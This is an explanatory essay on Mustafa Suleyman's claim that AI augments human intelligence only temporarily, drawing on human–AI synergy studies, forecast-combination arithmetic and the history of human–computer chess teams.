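# Is AI's augmentation of human intelligence temporary?

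## What does it mean to say that AI augments people only for a time?

Artificial intelligence (AI) augments a person when it helps them do a task better than they could unaided. For example, it augments a translator who corrects a machine's draft or a programmer who leaves the routine parts of a program to software. People disagree about how long this can last. Some expect AI to keep making people more capable as it improves. Others think augmentation is a stage that will end when machines can do the work alone.

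Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, expects AI's augmentation of people to end. In August 2023 he told the American writer Sam Harris that AI systems are "only temporarily augmenting" human intelligence (Harris 2023, *Can We Contain Artificial Intelligence?*, episode 332 of the podcast *Making Sense*). Suleyman was then running Inflection AI, which offered a personal AI assistant. He later moved to Microsoft, where he was still head of its AI division in November 2026 (Landymore 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*). His remark is more interesting than ordinary sales talk because he was selling augmentation while predicting its end, though a founder also has reasons to make his technology sound powerful.

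Suleyman was answering a question from Harris about jobs. Harris doubted the common expectation that AI will repeat the history of farming, in which machines took over the work and people moved to better jobs. Earlier machines had replaced particular kinds of labour, he said, whereas people now envisage "a true replacement for human intelligence". He asked how confident Suleyman was that everyone could retrain and find paid work.

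Suleyman said he had never found the comparison with farming compelling either. In his view, the makers of AI models are deliberately trying to replace human cognitive abilities and have been working through them one by one.

### The argument in five steps

Put together with what he says elsewhere in the conversation, his answer comes to this:

1. The capability of AI grows exponentially and will continue to.
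2. Developers are building the systems to reproduce human cognitive abilities, and no ability stays reserved for people.
3. So at some point a person working with such a system adds nothing to it.
4. The systems also become cheap and spread everywhere.
5. So the long-run question is how to keep them under human control.

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each period, such as a tenfold rise every year. The figures that Suleyman gave Harris are for the computation that goes into AI. Inflection's 2023 models used about five billion times as much computation as a 2013 DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games, which is nearly a tenfold increase each year for a decade. But the argument depends on growth in what AI systems can do, which could slow even if computation kept rising.

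Suleyman bases his claim that no ability is reserved for people on both what developers aim to do and what they have already done. *The Coming Wave*, by Suleyman and Bhaskar, says that DeepMind's founders wanted a system that could "imitate and then eventually outperform all human cognitive abilities", including empathy and creativity. Suleyman told Harris that developers had started with recognizing images and speech, gone on to generating sound and pictures, and by then reached text. Only two or three years before, he said, people would have sworn that machines could never be creative or show empathy, and he thought both predictions had plainly failed. That is a strong claim about empathy, and the founders' aim doesn't show that they will achieve it. Still, machines have acquired abilities that people had declared safe, which is a fair reason to distrust the next such declaration.

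He had been making this case for years. Not long after founding DeepMind, he presented it to a dozen technology founders and chief executives. He asked them about the new jobs that usually appear when old ones go: "what if AI could simply do most of those as well?" They were not persuaded, and replied that AI would create new demand and new jobs, and that it would augment people.

None of this depends on a machine that suddenly improves itself beyond human understanding. Suleyman told Harris that talk of superintelligence had been a distraction, and that over ten to twenty years capable systems were more likely to spread into many hands. He therefore adds falling costs to the argument. Almost every important technology since stone tools, Suleyman and Bhaskar write, has followed a "seemingly immutable law": it gets cheaper and easier to use, and then it proliferates. According to a review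 in Issues in Science and Technology, professional historians of technology would find the book's picture of successive waves simplistic. Spread matters whether or not people stop contributing. An AI that could do everything would still leave most people's work unchanged if it were very expensive to run, so a less capable one that cost almost nothing could have a greater effect. This leads Suleyman to what he calls containment, meaning people's ability to limit a technology or shut it down.

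Suleyman attached a condition to his forecast: "If these exponential trajectories continue". Someone who thinks the trends will flatten can accept his reasoning and still reject the forecast. He also declined to argue about dates. Five, ten or fifteen years made no difference to him, and he asked Harris to think about thirty. Elsewhere he has given time frames. *DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman warns AI is a 'fundamentally labor replacing' tool* (Daniel, 2024) reports that he expected augmentation "for the next couple decades". *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that he said AI would not take over white-collar jobs within 18 months.

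A year of slow progress can't refute the claim that augmentation is temporary if the claim gives no date. But leaving out the date also makes the claim less useful, because "temporary" could mean five years or a century, and a student choosing a profession would want to know which.

Harris asked whether people would find paid work, but Suleyman replied about ability, and employment doesn't depend only on ability. An employer may keep paying someone who no longer improves the result, because the law requires a signature or because customers like to deal with a person. An employer may also drop someone who still improves the result a little, because the improvement isn't worth a salary.

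### What would have to end

To test the claim that the person eventually adds nothing, we need to know what to compare. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish human augmentation, where a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, from synergy, where they do better than either one alone.

In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time by themselves and 69% of the time when they saw an AI's verdict before deciding. The AI by itself was right 73% of the time. The AI augmented people's judgment by making them more accurate, but there was no synergy because people using the AI were still less accurate than the AI alone.

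The same experimenters gave people another task, classifying pictures of birds, with an AI of the same accuracy. There the partnership worked.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

A little algebra shows how the two measures are related. Write H for the person's score alone, M for the machine's score alone and J for their joint score. Then:

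- augmentation = J − H
- synergy = J − max(H, M), where max(H, M) is the higher of the two solo scores

While the person is better than the machine, augmentation and synergy are equal, as with the birds. Once the machine is better, augmentation equals synergy plus the machine's lead, M − H. For the hotel reviews, that is −4 + 18 = 14.

Suppose the website buys software that is right 95% of the time, and the moderators learn to accept every verdict, so the joint score is 95. Augmentation rises from 14 points to 40, but synergy is zero because the moderators contribute nothing. If the next version is right 99% of the time, augmentation grows again.

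So synergy can end while augmentation continues, and the dispute depends on this distinction. Chess is the clearest example. Someone who consults a modern chess engine will always play better than they would without it, even if they only copy its moves, and the gain grows as engines improve. Whether such a player adds anything to the engine is a separate question, which chess players tried to settle in tournaments.

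Under these definitions, Suleyman's sentence is literally false, because AI will go on augmenting anyone who has access to it for as long as it is better than they are at something they want done. But he also told Harris that AI would "turbocharge an existing human" only for a while, which makes his meaning clearer. A turbocharger adds power to an engine that is already running, and here the engine is the human. He thinks synergy is temporary, because he expects that people will eventually add nothing to what AI can do alone.

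Much of the evidence cited for lasting partnership can't bear on this, because it concerns only augmentation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 measurements from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI, which produces text or images. Only 171 of those measurements came with a test of the AI working by itself. The rest can show whether people did better or worse with help, but not whether the AI would have done as well without them. Where the comparison was possible, the average followed the same pattern as the hotel reviews.

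The gain over an unaided person, or augmentation, can also mislead because the person's own skill may change. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, gives an invented example in which the score of a person and an AI working as a team falls from 90 to 85, while the person's unaided score falls from 80 to 70. Augmentation rises from 10 points to 15, although the work has got worse. Synergy, the team's gain over the better of the person and the AI working alone, stays at 10 points if the AI alone scores 75 throughout, because the team is compared first with the person's 80 and then with the AI's 75. Augmentation may therefore grow because the assistance has improved or because the person has become less skilled, and the separate scores are needed to tell which.

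The bird pictures also expose a gap in Suleyman's reasoning. The AI was eight points worse than people at that task, but it still raised the joint score by nine. A weaker partner can be useful if its mistakes fall in different places and someone can tell whose judgement to trust in each case. The same could hold for a person who is weaker than the AI. So showing that AI is better than people at a task does not establish that people add nothing to the AI's work, although both were true for the hotel reviews. A forecast that people will drop out of every task depends on people adding nothing, and a trend in the ability of AI alone supports only the claim that AI is better.

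Automation means that the AI does the task from start to finish and no person contributes. On the travel website, the software would read the reviews and delete the fakes itself. An organisation decides whether and when to automate, and this need not coincide with the end of synergy. The website could automate before synergy ends, to save wages, or never, because hotel owners want a person to handle their complaints. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that augmentation is the sensible thing to measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation.

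Engineers and lawyers describe the person's control over such a system by their position relative to the "loop" of its decisions:

- **In the loop:** a moderator takes part in or approves each deletion.
- **On the loop:** the software deletes reviews without asking, while a moderator supervises and can step in to stop it or restore a review.
- **Out of the loop:** no one supervises and no one is in a position to step in.

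These terms describe who has authority and don't guarantee good results. The people in the hotel experiment were fully in the loop, since they made the final decision on every review, but their results were worse than the AI's alone. A person also made the final decision, after seeing the AI's output, in more than 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined in 2024. A website might still prefer to have a person decide, accepting four more mistakes per hundred reviews so that someone is accountable for each deletion.

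### The older idea of a partnership

A tradition dating from the early days of computing opposes Suleyman's view, though one of its founders, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, partly agreed with him. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed joining people and computers as closely as a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work in between. When Licklider tracked his own working hours, he found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through chores such as finding information and plotting graphs. He distinguished symbiosis from what he called semi-automatic systems, whose designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short, leaving the remaining operators to do mainly what had proved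 infeasible to automate. In such a system, a person's role ends when engineers improve the machine enough to take it over.

Yet Licklider did not think symbiosis would last either. He conceded "dominance in the distant future" to machines alone and promised only "a fairly long interim" of joint work, in which humans alone would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had guessed that machines could do much military problem solving alone by 1980, which left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500", he added. Suleyman made the same argument 63 years later and also refused to name a date, but he emphasizes what comes after the interim, whereas Licklider thought the interim would be the most creative period in human history and wanted to get on with it.

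Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set no end date for augmentation. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defines it as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. Engelbart imagined an architect designing a building with a computer as a "clerk" that calculates, for example, when a window will throw glare onto the road. He counted language, methods and training as means of augmentation, along with machines, and argued that improving any one of them would lead to improvements in the others. He saw no need to wait for more intelligent computers, and expected the gains to continue until every contributing discipline had come to a standstill. These are all gains over what the person could do before. He had no reason to ask how well the computer would do without the architect, since no computer of 1962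 could design a building. So people could become ever more capable, as he forecast, even if Suleyman is right that the computer will one day not need the architect.

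## When does adding a person stop improving the result?

A person who has fallen behind an AI can still improve its results, as the weaker AI did with the bird pictures. How far behind the person can fall and still help depends on how the two judgements are weighted and whether the person and the AI make the same mistakes. The easiest case to work through is when each estimates a number.

Suppose an estate agent and an AI both predict what a house will sell for, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The agent typically misses by £20,000 and the AI by £10,000. In units of £10,000, the variance of the agent's errors (the average of their squares) is 4, and the AI's is 1. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so knowing the agent's error on a house doesn't help predict the AI's.

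Someone now combines the estimates, giving weight w to the agent's and 1 − w to the AI's. If h is the variance of the human's errors and m that of the machine's, then:

- variance of the combined estimate = w²h + (1 − w)²m
- best weight on the person: w = m / (h + m)
- variance at the best weight = hm / (h + m)

The best weight on the agent's estimate here is one fifth, so if the agent estimates £320,000 and the AI estimates £300,000, the best combined estimate is £304,000. Compared with using the AI alone, combining the two cuts the variance from 1 to 0.8 and the typical miss from £10,000 to about £8,900. The agent helps despite being much less accurate, because the two sometimes miss on opposite sides of the true price and their errors partly cancel.

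But a person who trusts their own judgement may prefer to give both estimates equal weight. A plain average has a variance of (h + m)/4, which is 1.25 here, so the pair does worse than the AI alone. This happens whenever (h + m)/4 is greater than m, which means the person's variance is more than three times the AI's.

The more accurate the AI is relative to the agent, the less room there is for error in weighting their estimates. Adding the agent's estimate improves on the AI's at any weight below twice the best one, so in this example any weight below 0.4 helps. If the agent's variance is 100 and the AI's is still 1, the best weight is 1/101. Even that weight lowers the variance by only about 1%, which takes some £50 off a typical miss of £10,000, and a weight above about 2% makes the result worse than the AI's own. In theory, a person whose errors are independent of the AI's always helps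 a little, but the help becomes too small to be worth a fee and is easily lost by giving the person too much weight.

Forecasters have used this arithmetic since 1969, when Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for a pair of forecasts. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues review the work since then in *Forecast combinations* (2022) and report that a plain average is hard to beat. Forecasters don't know the true variances, so they have to estimate the weights, and errors in those estimates can make the result worse than equal weights would. But the success of averaging depends heavily on the forecasts being similarly accurate, and adding an inaccurate one can make the combination worse. Splitting the difference therefore suits colleagues of similar ability, but not a person working with an AI that is far ahead of them.

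### When both make the same mistakes

Independence is a generous assumption. An agent and an AI that both rely on last year's sales in the same street will both go wrong if the street has changed. Correlation, written r, measures how far their errors move together, from 0 for no connection to 1 for perfect agreement. It adds a term, 2w(1 − w)r√(hm), to the combined variance, and the best weight on the person becomes:

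w = (m − r√(hm)) / (h + m − 2r√(hm))

| Agent's variance (AI's is 1) | Correlation | Best weight on agent | Variance at best weight | Variance of plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 25.25 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.00 | 25.75 |

The best weight for the person's estimate reaches zero when the correlation between their errors and the AI's equals the AI's typical error divided by the person's. That ratio is £10,000/£20,000, or 0.5, for the first agent and 0.1 for the agent with a variance of 100. So a better AI lowers the best weight for the person's estimate, and a smaller correlation is enough to bring it to zero.

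Beyond that point, the best weight for the agent's estimate turns negative. At a correlation of 0.7 it is about −0.18, and the variance is 0.93, slightly lower than the AI's alone. The agent's error has become an exaggerated version of the AI's, so the best estimate lies beyond the AI's figure, in the direction away from the agent's. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang accept in *Too similar to combine?* that this has merits, but show that it is not optimal. Even this agent's estimate can therefore improve the result statistically, though using it this way isn't what people usually mean by partnership.

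In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had people and image-recognition programs label 4,800 pictures. The correlation in confidence about the labels was about 0.4 between a person and a program, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. Adding a person to a program therefore brought in more new information than adding a second program. If the 0.4 figure held for house prices, the agent would be useful until their typical error was two and a half times the AI's. That is only a rough guide, because the correlations are for confidence in picture labels, not errors in house prices. A statistical model also combined the answers, so nobody had to decide whether to trust the machine.

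More recent evidence is less encouraging. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives the pattern of errors that a human-AI partnership needs and finds that current models do not naturally produce it on a range of real forecasting tests. Prompting the models to err in the opposite direction from people had limited effect.

### What happens as the AI improves

The example shows the agent at a single level of capability. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the whole course of a partnership as the AI improves. In the model, there are many small clues about the quantity in question. The person has some, the AI has some, and each averages their own. Averaging more clues gives a more precise estimate, where precision is one divided by the variance, so an AI's capability is in effect the number of clues it uses.

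Overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, so it is 0 when every clue is new to them and near 1 when few are. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends more on the field of work than on the AI model. A stronger model takes more clues from the same pool, so the share the person already has stays roughly the same.

The estate agent, with a variance of 4, has a quarter as much information as an AI with a variance of 1. If the AI has all of the agent's clues, they make up a quarter of its own, so the overlap is 0.25. The correlation is then exactly 0.5, the point at which the agent's best weight reached zero. A person who combined the information perfectly would therefore keep improving the result until the AI had all of their clues.

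Separate clues can matter more than the house-price example suggests. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI that each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is only 6.5%, too low to justify treatment. If both do, and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83.1%, which can be high enough.

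But people do not combine information perfectly. Amin and colleagues study a common failing called correlation neglect, in which someone treats another opinion as independent when it rests on evidence they have already used. For example, a doctor might read a test result, then see an AI recommendation that already takes the test into account, and treat the agreement as confirmation, counting the same evidence twice.

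Let P be the precision of the person's information, A that of the AI's, and K that of what was known beforehand, and let T be the sum of all three. The expected squared errors are:

- person alone: 1/(K + P)
- AI alone: 1/(K + A)
- person with AI, neglecting correlation: 1/T + 2λA/T²

If the sources really were independent, the person with AI would have an error of 1/T. The rest is the price of overlap. Which arrangement does best depends on how large the overlap is. With K and P both set to 1, as in the paper's own illustrations, the formulas give these turning points:

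| Overlap | Best arrangement as the AI's precision rises |
|---|---|
| Low (λ = 0.45) | Person with AI from the start, then AI alone once it is about 1.55 times as precise as the person |
| Middle (λ = 0.67) | Person alone until the AI reaches 0.68 of the person's precision, then person with AI up to about 1.10 times, then AI alone |
| High (λ = 0.85) | Person alone until the AI matches them, then AI alone |

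The boundary between low and middle overlap is always one half. Below it, most of the AI's clues are new to the person, so even a weak AI helps a person who double-counts. Above it, a weak AI makes the result worse because it adds little information and a lot of false confidence. With these numbers, the boundary between middle and high overlap is 0.75, and beyond it the person and the AI together never do better than the better of the two alone.

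In all three cases the AI alone eventually does best, and Amin and colleagues call automation inevitable unless people learn to use AI better. In their model, a person who combined the information correctly would never do worse than the AI alone, so the case for removing the person depends entirely on misuse. The model also implies that automation is not always inevitable, because the AI can only use clues it can access. If those run out before it is 1.55 times as precise as the person, the low-overlap partnership never ends. New sensors or new access to records would give the AI more clues. So Suleyman can be right about such a task only if the AI obtains nearly everything the person knows or people keep using it badly.

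### What the experiments found

People seem to use AI badly, judging by a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They kept 74 of the 5,126 papers they found, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effect measurements.

They used Hedges' g to compare tasks as different as diagnosing disease and writing text. This measure is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

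| Person and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better of the two, deciding tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better of the two, creating tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Better of the two, where the person was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

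The last two rows are the most relevant to Suleyman's claim. When the person was better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding the person made the result worse than the AI's alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is another form of the estate agent's problem, because someone choosing between two verdicts can't average them but can still overrule the AI too often.

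Deciding meant choosing from a fixed set of options, and creating meant producing something open-ended, such as a text or picture. The positive estimate for creating comes from only 34 measurements, and the true effect could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creative work mixes inspiration with routine filling-in, so each partner can do the part that suits it. In most of the deciding experiments, however, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts in advance, too few to show whether that works.

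The review covers experiments from before the middle of 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, their October 2026 update on generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find and read the studies, and got much the same result. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. That shortfall comes from 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without eight outliers, so it isn't evidence that partnerships have got worse since 2023. Synergy was greater where the person and AI divided the work, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory. They also checked only small samples of the agents' work. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the models it covers must be older than those on sale when it came out.

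Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) make a good case, in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, that people could add more if they had the chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions that gave people such feedback. Without it, people can't learn how much weight to give their own judgement.

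Synergy tended to be positive, at 0.30, where people got both feedback and an explanation of the AI's verdict, and was −0.31 where they got explanations without feedback. The positive figure comes from 24 measurements, and the true effect might be zero. No experiment assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could account for the gap. I expect some of the gap would remain in a randomised trial, because feedback plainly helps people learn when to trust the AI. But learning can't do more than bring a person to the best weight. Reaching that weight turns a loss into a 20% reduction in variance for the first estate agent, but reduces variance by only 1% for the agent with a variance of 100.

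### Is accuracy too narrow a test?

Some philosophers think experiments of this kind set too low a standard for a partnership. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object to using relative accuracy as the only standard for complementarity, another word for synergy. A person and an AI that are both very inaccurate can pass the test by being slightly less inaccurate together. A team can also pass on average while making more mistakes about some group of patients. Nobody can run the test until the right answers are known, so it doesn't help a doctor decide what to do about the patient in the room. It also counts a tiny gain that takes hours of checking as equal to a large one that takes no extra work.

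They propose treating past synergy as one piece of evidence that a person and an AI form a reliable process, one whose results a patient or regulator has reason to accept. Other evidence would include sound validation, fair results across groups, trained users and someone accountable for mistakes. They concede that a process can be reliable without synergy. If an AI were perfect at a task, no team could beat it, but a person who deferred to it would still be part of a reliable process.

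This is a persuasive account of what a hospital should want, but it does much less to show that people will go on contributing. A person who defers to a perfect AI is reliable only because the AI is, so removing them would not make the process worse. If fairness or caution matters, we can likewise ask whether the AI does better on that measure with a person than without one. Heydari allows for this by letting the value of a system include effort, reliability or welfare as well as accuracy, so long as the evaluator states the trade-offs. Counting effort makes the test harder to pass, because a person who reduces the typical error by £50 must also cost less than £50.

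An organisation may also want to compare AI-assisted work with its current practice. Heydari cites a breast-screening trial in which radiologists with AI support found a similar number of cancers to two radiologists without AI, with 44.3% less reading work. A hospital deciding whether to adopt AI support needs that comparison, but it doesn't show whether the radiologists with AI did better than the AI alone would have.

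## What happened to human-computer teams in chess?

Chess players can make the comparison that the breast-screening trial left out, because people, computers and teams of the two have all played tournaments under the same rules. They also have a long record to draw on. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today's strongest chess programs, which players call engines, far exceed Deep Blue's strength, according to Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*

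Kasparov responded by proposing that people play with the machines. In June 1998 he played a six-game, computer-assisted match in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, each player had an hour per game and could have his program work through the moves he was considering. In two games they could also search a database of millions of past games. The match ended 3–3. At this stage the person proposed and chose the moves, while the engine checked where they led. Since both men had an engine, the tie can't show how much it helped.

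### The amateurs who won in 2005

Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online "freestyle" chess tournaments, known as the PAL/CSS events. Entrants could use any help, including computers and friends. Near the end of the first tournament, ChessBase, whose server hosted it, tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer (*Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, 2005). Four days later, two amateurs from New Hampshire won the tournament.

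Steven Cramton was rated 1685 and Zackary Stephen about 1,400, roughly 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters they faced. Without computers, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent should expect to score about three points in a thousand games. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the pair went further in the tournament than Hydra, a giant chess machine, and then won 2.5 to 1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from computers and a stronger colleague.

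They did this on three ordinary computers, running mainly two commercial engines, Shredder and Fritz. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they say they usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each then investigated different moves, and they compared the engines' evaluations of the promising ones. They knew which kinds of position each engine tended to misjudge. They had also prepared their openings. In the game that put them ahead in the final, Stephen used a line he had tested in hundreds of games on the server. The pair added little chess strength of their own, but they chose which moves the engines analyzed and which engine to trust.

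By the sixth tournament, in 2007, an engine playing alone was a serious rival to human-computer teams. Mission Control, an engine running on 32 processors, came first among 112 entrants in the main stage and sixth of ten in the final (Nickel 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). In its first game of the final, a human-computer team steered it into a sharp, fashionable line and played a fairly new move. The engine kept playing quickly and missed an attack that depended on a sacrifice several moves later, beyond its horizon, the point at which it stopped calculating.

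A person clearly added something in that game, but people contributed less during some other games in the same final. Dennis Breder intervened in only two of his nine games and still tied for second place. Nickel attributes this partly to a strong opening book, the store of prepared moves that an engine plays without calculating. On Nickel's list of freestyle ratings that July, Mission Control ranked fourth, though after only 17 games, and the 2005 winners ranked 33rd of 118. Teams could therefore still finish ahead of a very powerful engine ten years after Deep Blue, but people did much of their work before the game began.

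### Did the teams play better moves?

A tournament has few games, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the moves themselves. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* he had the engine Stockfish 4, released in August 2013, analyse the games, and he scored every performance of at least 100 moves in three ways:

- **Matching:** how often the player chose Stockfish's preferred move.
- **Raw error:** how much worse the player's moves were than Stockfish's on average, by Stockfish's own evaluation.
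- **Scaled error:** the same figure, adjusted because players give away more when they are well ahead or behind.

Regan compared the 850 performances from the eight PAL/CSS tournaments with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. About half of the engine performances came from world computer events and half from CEGT, a series of long matches between engines. The groups were almost equal in size, so each would take about half of the top places if they were equally good. Ranked by matching, the freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. Ranked by either measure of error, they took slightly less than half.

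These results are compatible if the teams found Stockfish's move more often but lost more when they missed it. For example, a team that matches Stockfish on 65% of moves and loses 0.1 of a pawn on each of the rest loses 0.035 of a pawn per move on average. So does an engine that matches on 60% of moves and loses 0.0875 of a pawn on each of the rest.

Regan attributes the teams' weaker showing on error to the CEGT engines, which did much better than the engines at other computer events. The comparison may be unfair to the teams, because the CEGT engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, while the freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds per move. The method also uses Stockfish to evaluate moves, so if a team found a better move than Stockfish did, it would count as an error, even though finding such moves is what a partnership is supposed to contribute.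 Regan had redone an earlier study for a related reason. It evaluated moves with the engine Rybka 3, and many of the teams had used earlier versions of Rybka. The new figures suggest that teams were roughly level with the best engines in those years, and perhaps a little ahead.

### From playing chess to choosing engines

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, asked which people did well once engines were allowed. They compared the results of 112 players who had entered tournaments with engines in ordinary chess, centaur games and engine games. Players could consult an engine throughout a centaur game, while in an engine game they chose and set up an engine beforehand and left it to play.

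| | Ordinary chess | Centaur games | Engine games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Share of games drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Effect of a higher chess rating on the chance of winning | +22 points | None detected | None detected |
| Effect of greater skill with engines | – | +7.6 points on the chance of winning | −8.4 points on the chance of losing |

A player rated 183 points (one standard deviation) above an opponent has a large advantage in ordinary chess but almost none when both sides have engines. The engine's rating didn't affect results, and Krakowski and colleagues point out that anyone can download a leading engine free or cheaply. A player's record in earlier centaur or engine tournaments did make a difference. The researchers suggest that skilled operators tune an engine to exploit a rival's weaknesses, or choose one that will surprise them.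 Of the 12 tournament winners whose backgrounds they found, ten had studied computing or data science.

The finding for engine games rests on only 122 games. A larger problem is that the study compares people with one another and not with an engine playing alone, so it can't show synergy. Skilled operators may win more because unskilled ones worsen their engines' play, just as the estate agent worsens the result by giving their own estimate too much weight. Few researchers have compared teams with unaided engines. Ciancarini and Pareschi classified 84 recent lines of chess research, and only seven evaluated synergy.

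Programs have since taken over some of the choosing. The economist Tyler Cowen recalled in a February 2024 Marginal Revolution post, *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, that the person in a freestyle team usually decided which program to follow when the programs disagreed, until engines became so strong that this no longer made sense. Engines of very different design later made the choice worth making again, but by then a program could make it. Researchers at DeepMind combined up to ten chess-playing systems, each trained for a different strategy, so that when one got stuck the program turned to another. The combination beat AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier chess program, on its own. This doesn't show that a program chooses better than a person would, but we no longer have reason to assume that only a person can choose.

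### Ten world champions

Correspondence chess should suit people best, since players may spend days on a move and have time to find what an engine has missed. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines. In the 1960s Hans Berliner won its world championship with twelve more wins than losses. The latest finals look very different:

| World championship final | Games | Drawn | Won |
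|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd (2020–2022) | 136 | 119 | 17, of which 13 were against one player |
| 33rd (2022–2025) | 136 | 126 | 10, all because one player died |
| 34th (from December 2024) | 105 | All those finished by August 2026 (54%) | 0 |

Jon Edwards of the United States won the 32nd correspondence chess title on a tiebreak, with two wins and fourteen draws. One win came from an opponent's clerical error in entering a move, and the other was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). The article counted only one ordinary win among the 120 games that didn't involve Edwards. In the 33rd final, the former champion A. S. Dronov died during play. The ten opponents who gained a win from his death had drawn all their other games, so they shared the title. Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*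 (2025) called this outcome "perhaps paradoxical". Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) reports that draws make up around 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments.

People may still improve an engine's moves even if they no longer raise its score, because chess may be a draw when both sides play perfectly. Experts have believed this since the nineteenth century, but nobody has proved it, and *The future of chess* (2023) still lists the result of perfect play as an open question. If it is true, and an engine alone already plays well enough never to lose, then someone who improves the engine's moves will draw every game, and so will someone who copies them. The joint score J and the engine's score M will then both be half a point per game, and synergy will be zero whatever the person does.

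In either case the person no longer affects the result, which may be all that matters to a correspondence player. But the reason matters if we use chess to predict what will happen in other fields. If people no longer help because engines find every good move a person could find, the same may happen to doctors. If people no longer help because the score can't rise above a draw, chess is a poor guide to medicine, where there is usually room for a better result.

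Organisers could test this by having teams and unattended engines start games from the same risky, unbalanced positions, which engine tournaments already use to avoid constant draws. Any difference in their scores would be the person's contribution. Nickel's federation began a different experiment in November 2025 with 13 players. When a game is drawn, the side with more material at the end gets three points and its opponent gets one. This scoring may detect smaller advantages, but all the entrants are people with engines, so the experiment will not show what an engine would score alone.

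### The champion's objection

In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), Edwards thinks people still matter and calls the machines "nowhere near powerful enough to make the moves". His main example is his win against the reigning Russian correspondence champion in a tournament that began in 2017. Edwards had prepared a bishop move that appeared to lose a piece, and engines rated it as bad for days. When he had them analyse a position a few moves later, they evaluated it as winning for White. He also chooses openings that lead to fixed pawn structures and allow long manoeuvring. In one such game in the final, the engines gave more than ten moves the same evaluation, so he followed his own plan.

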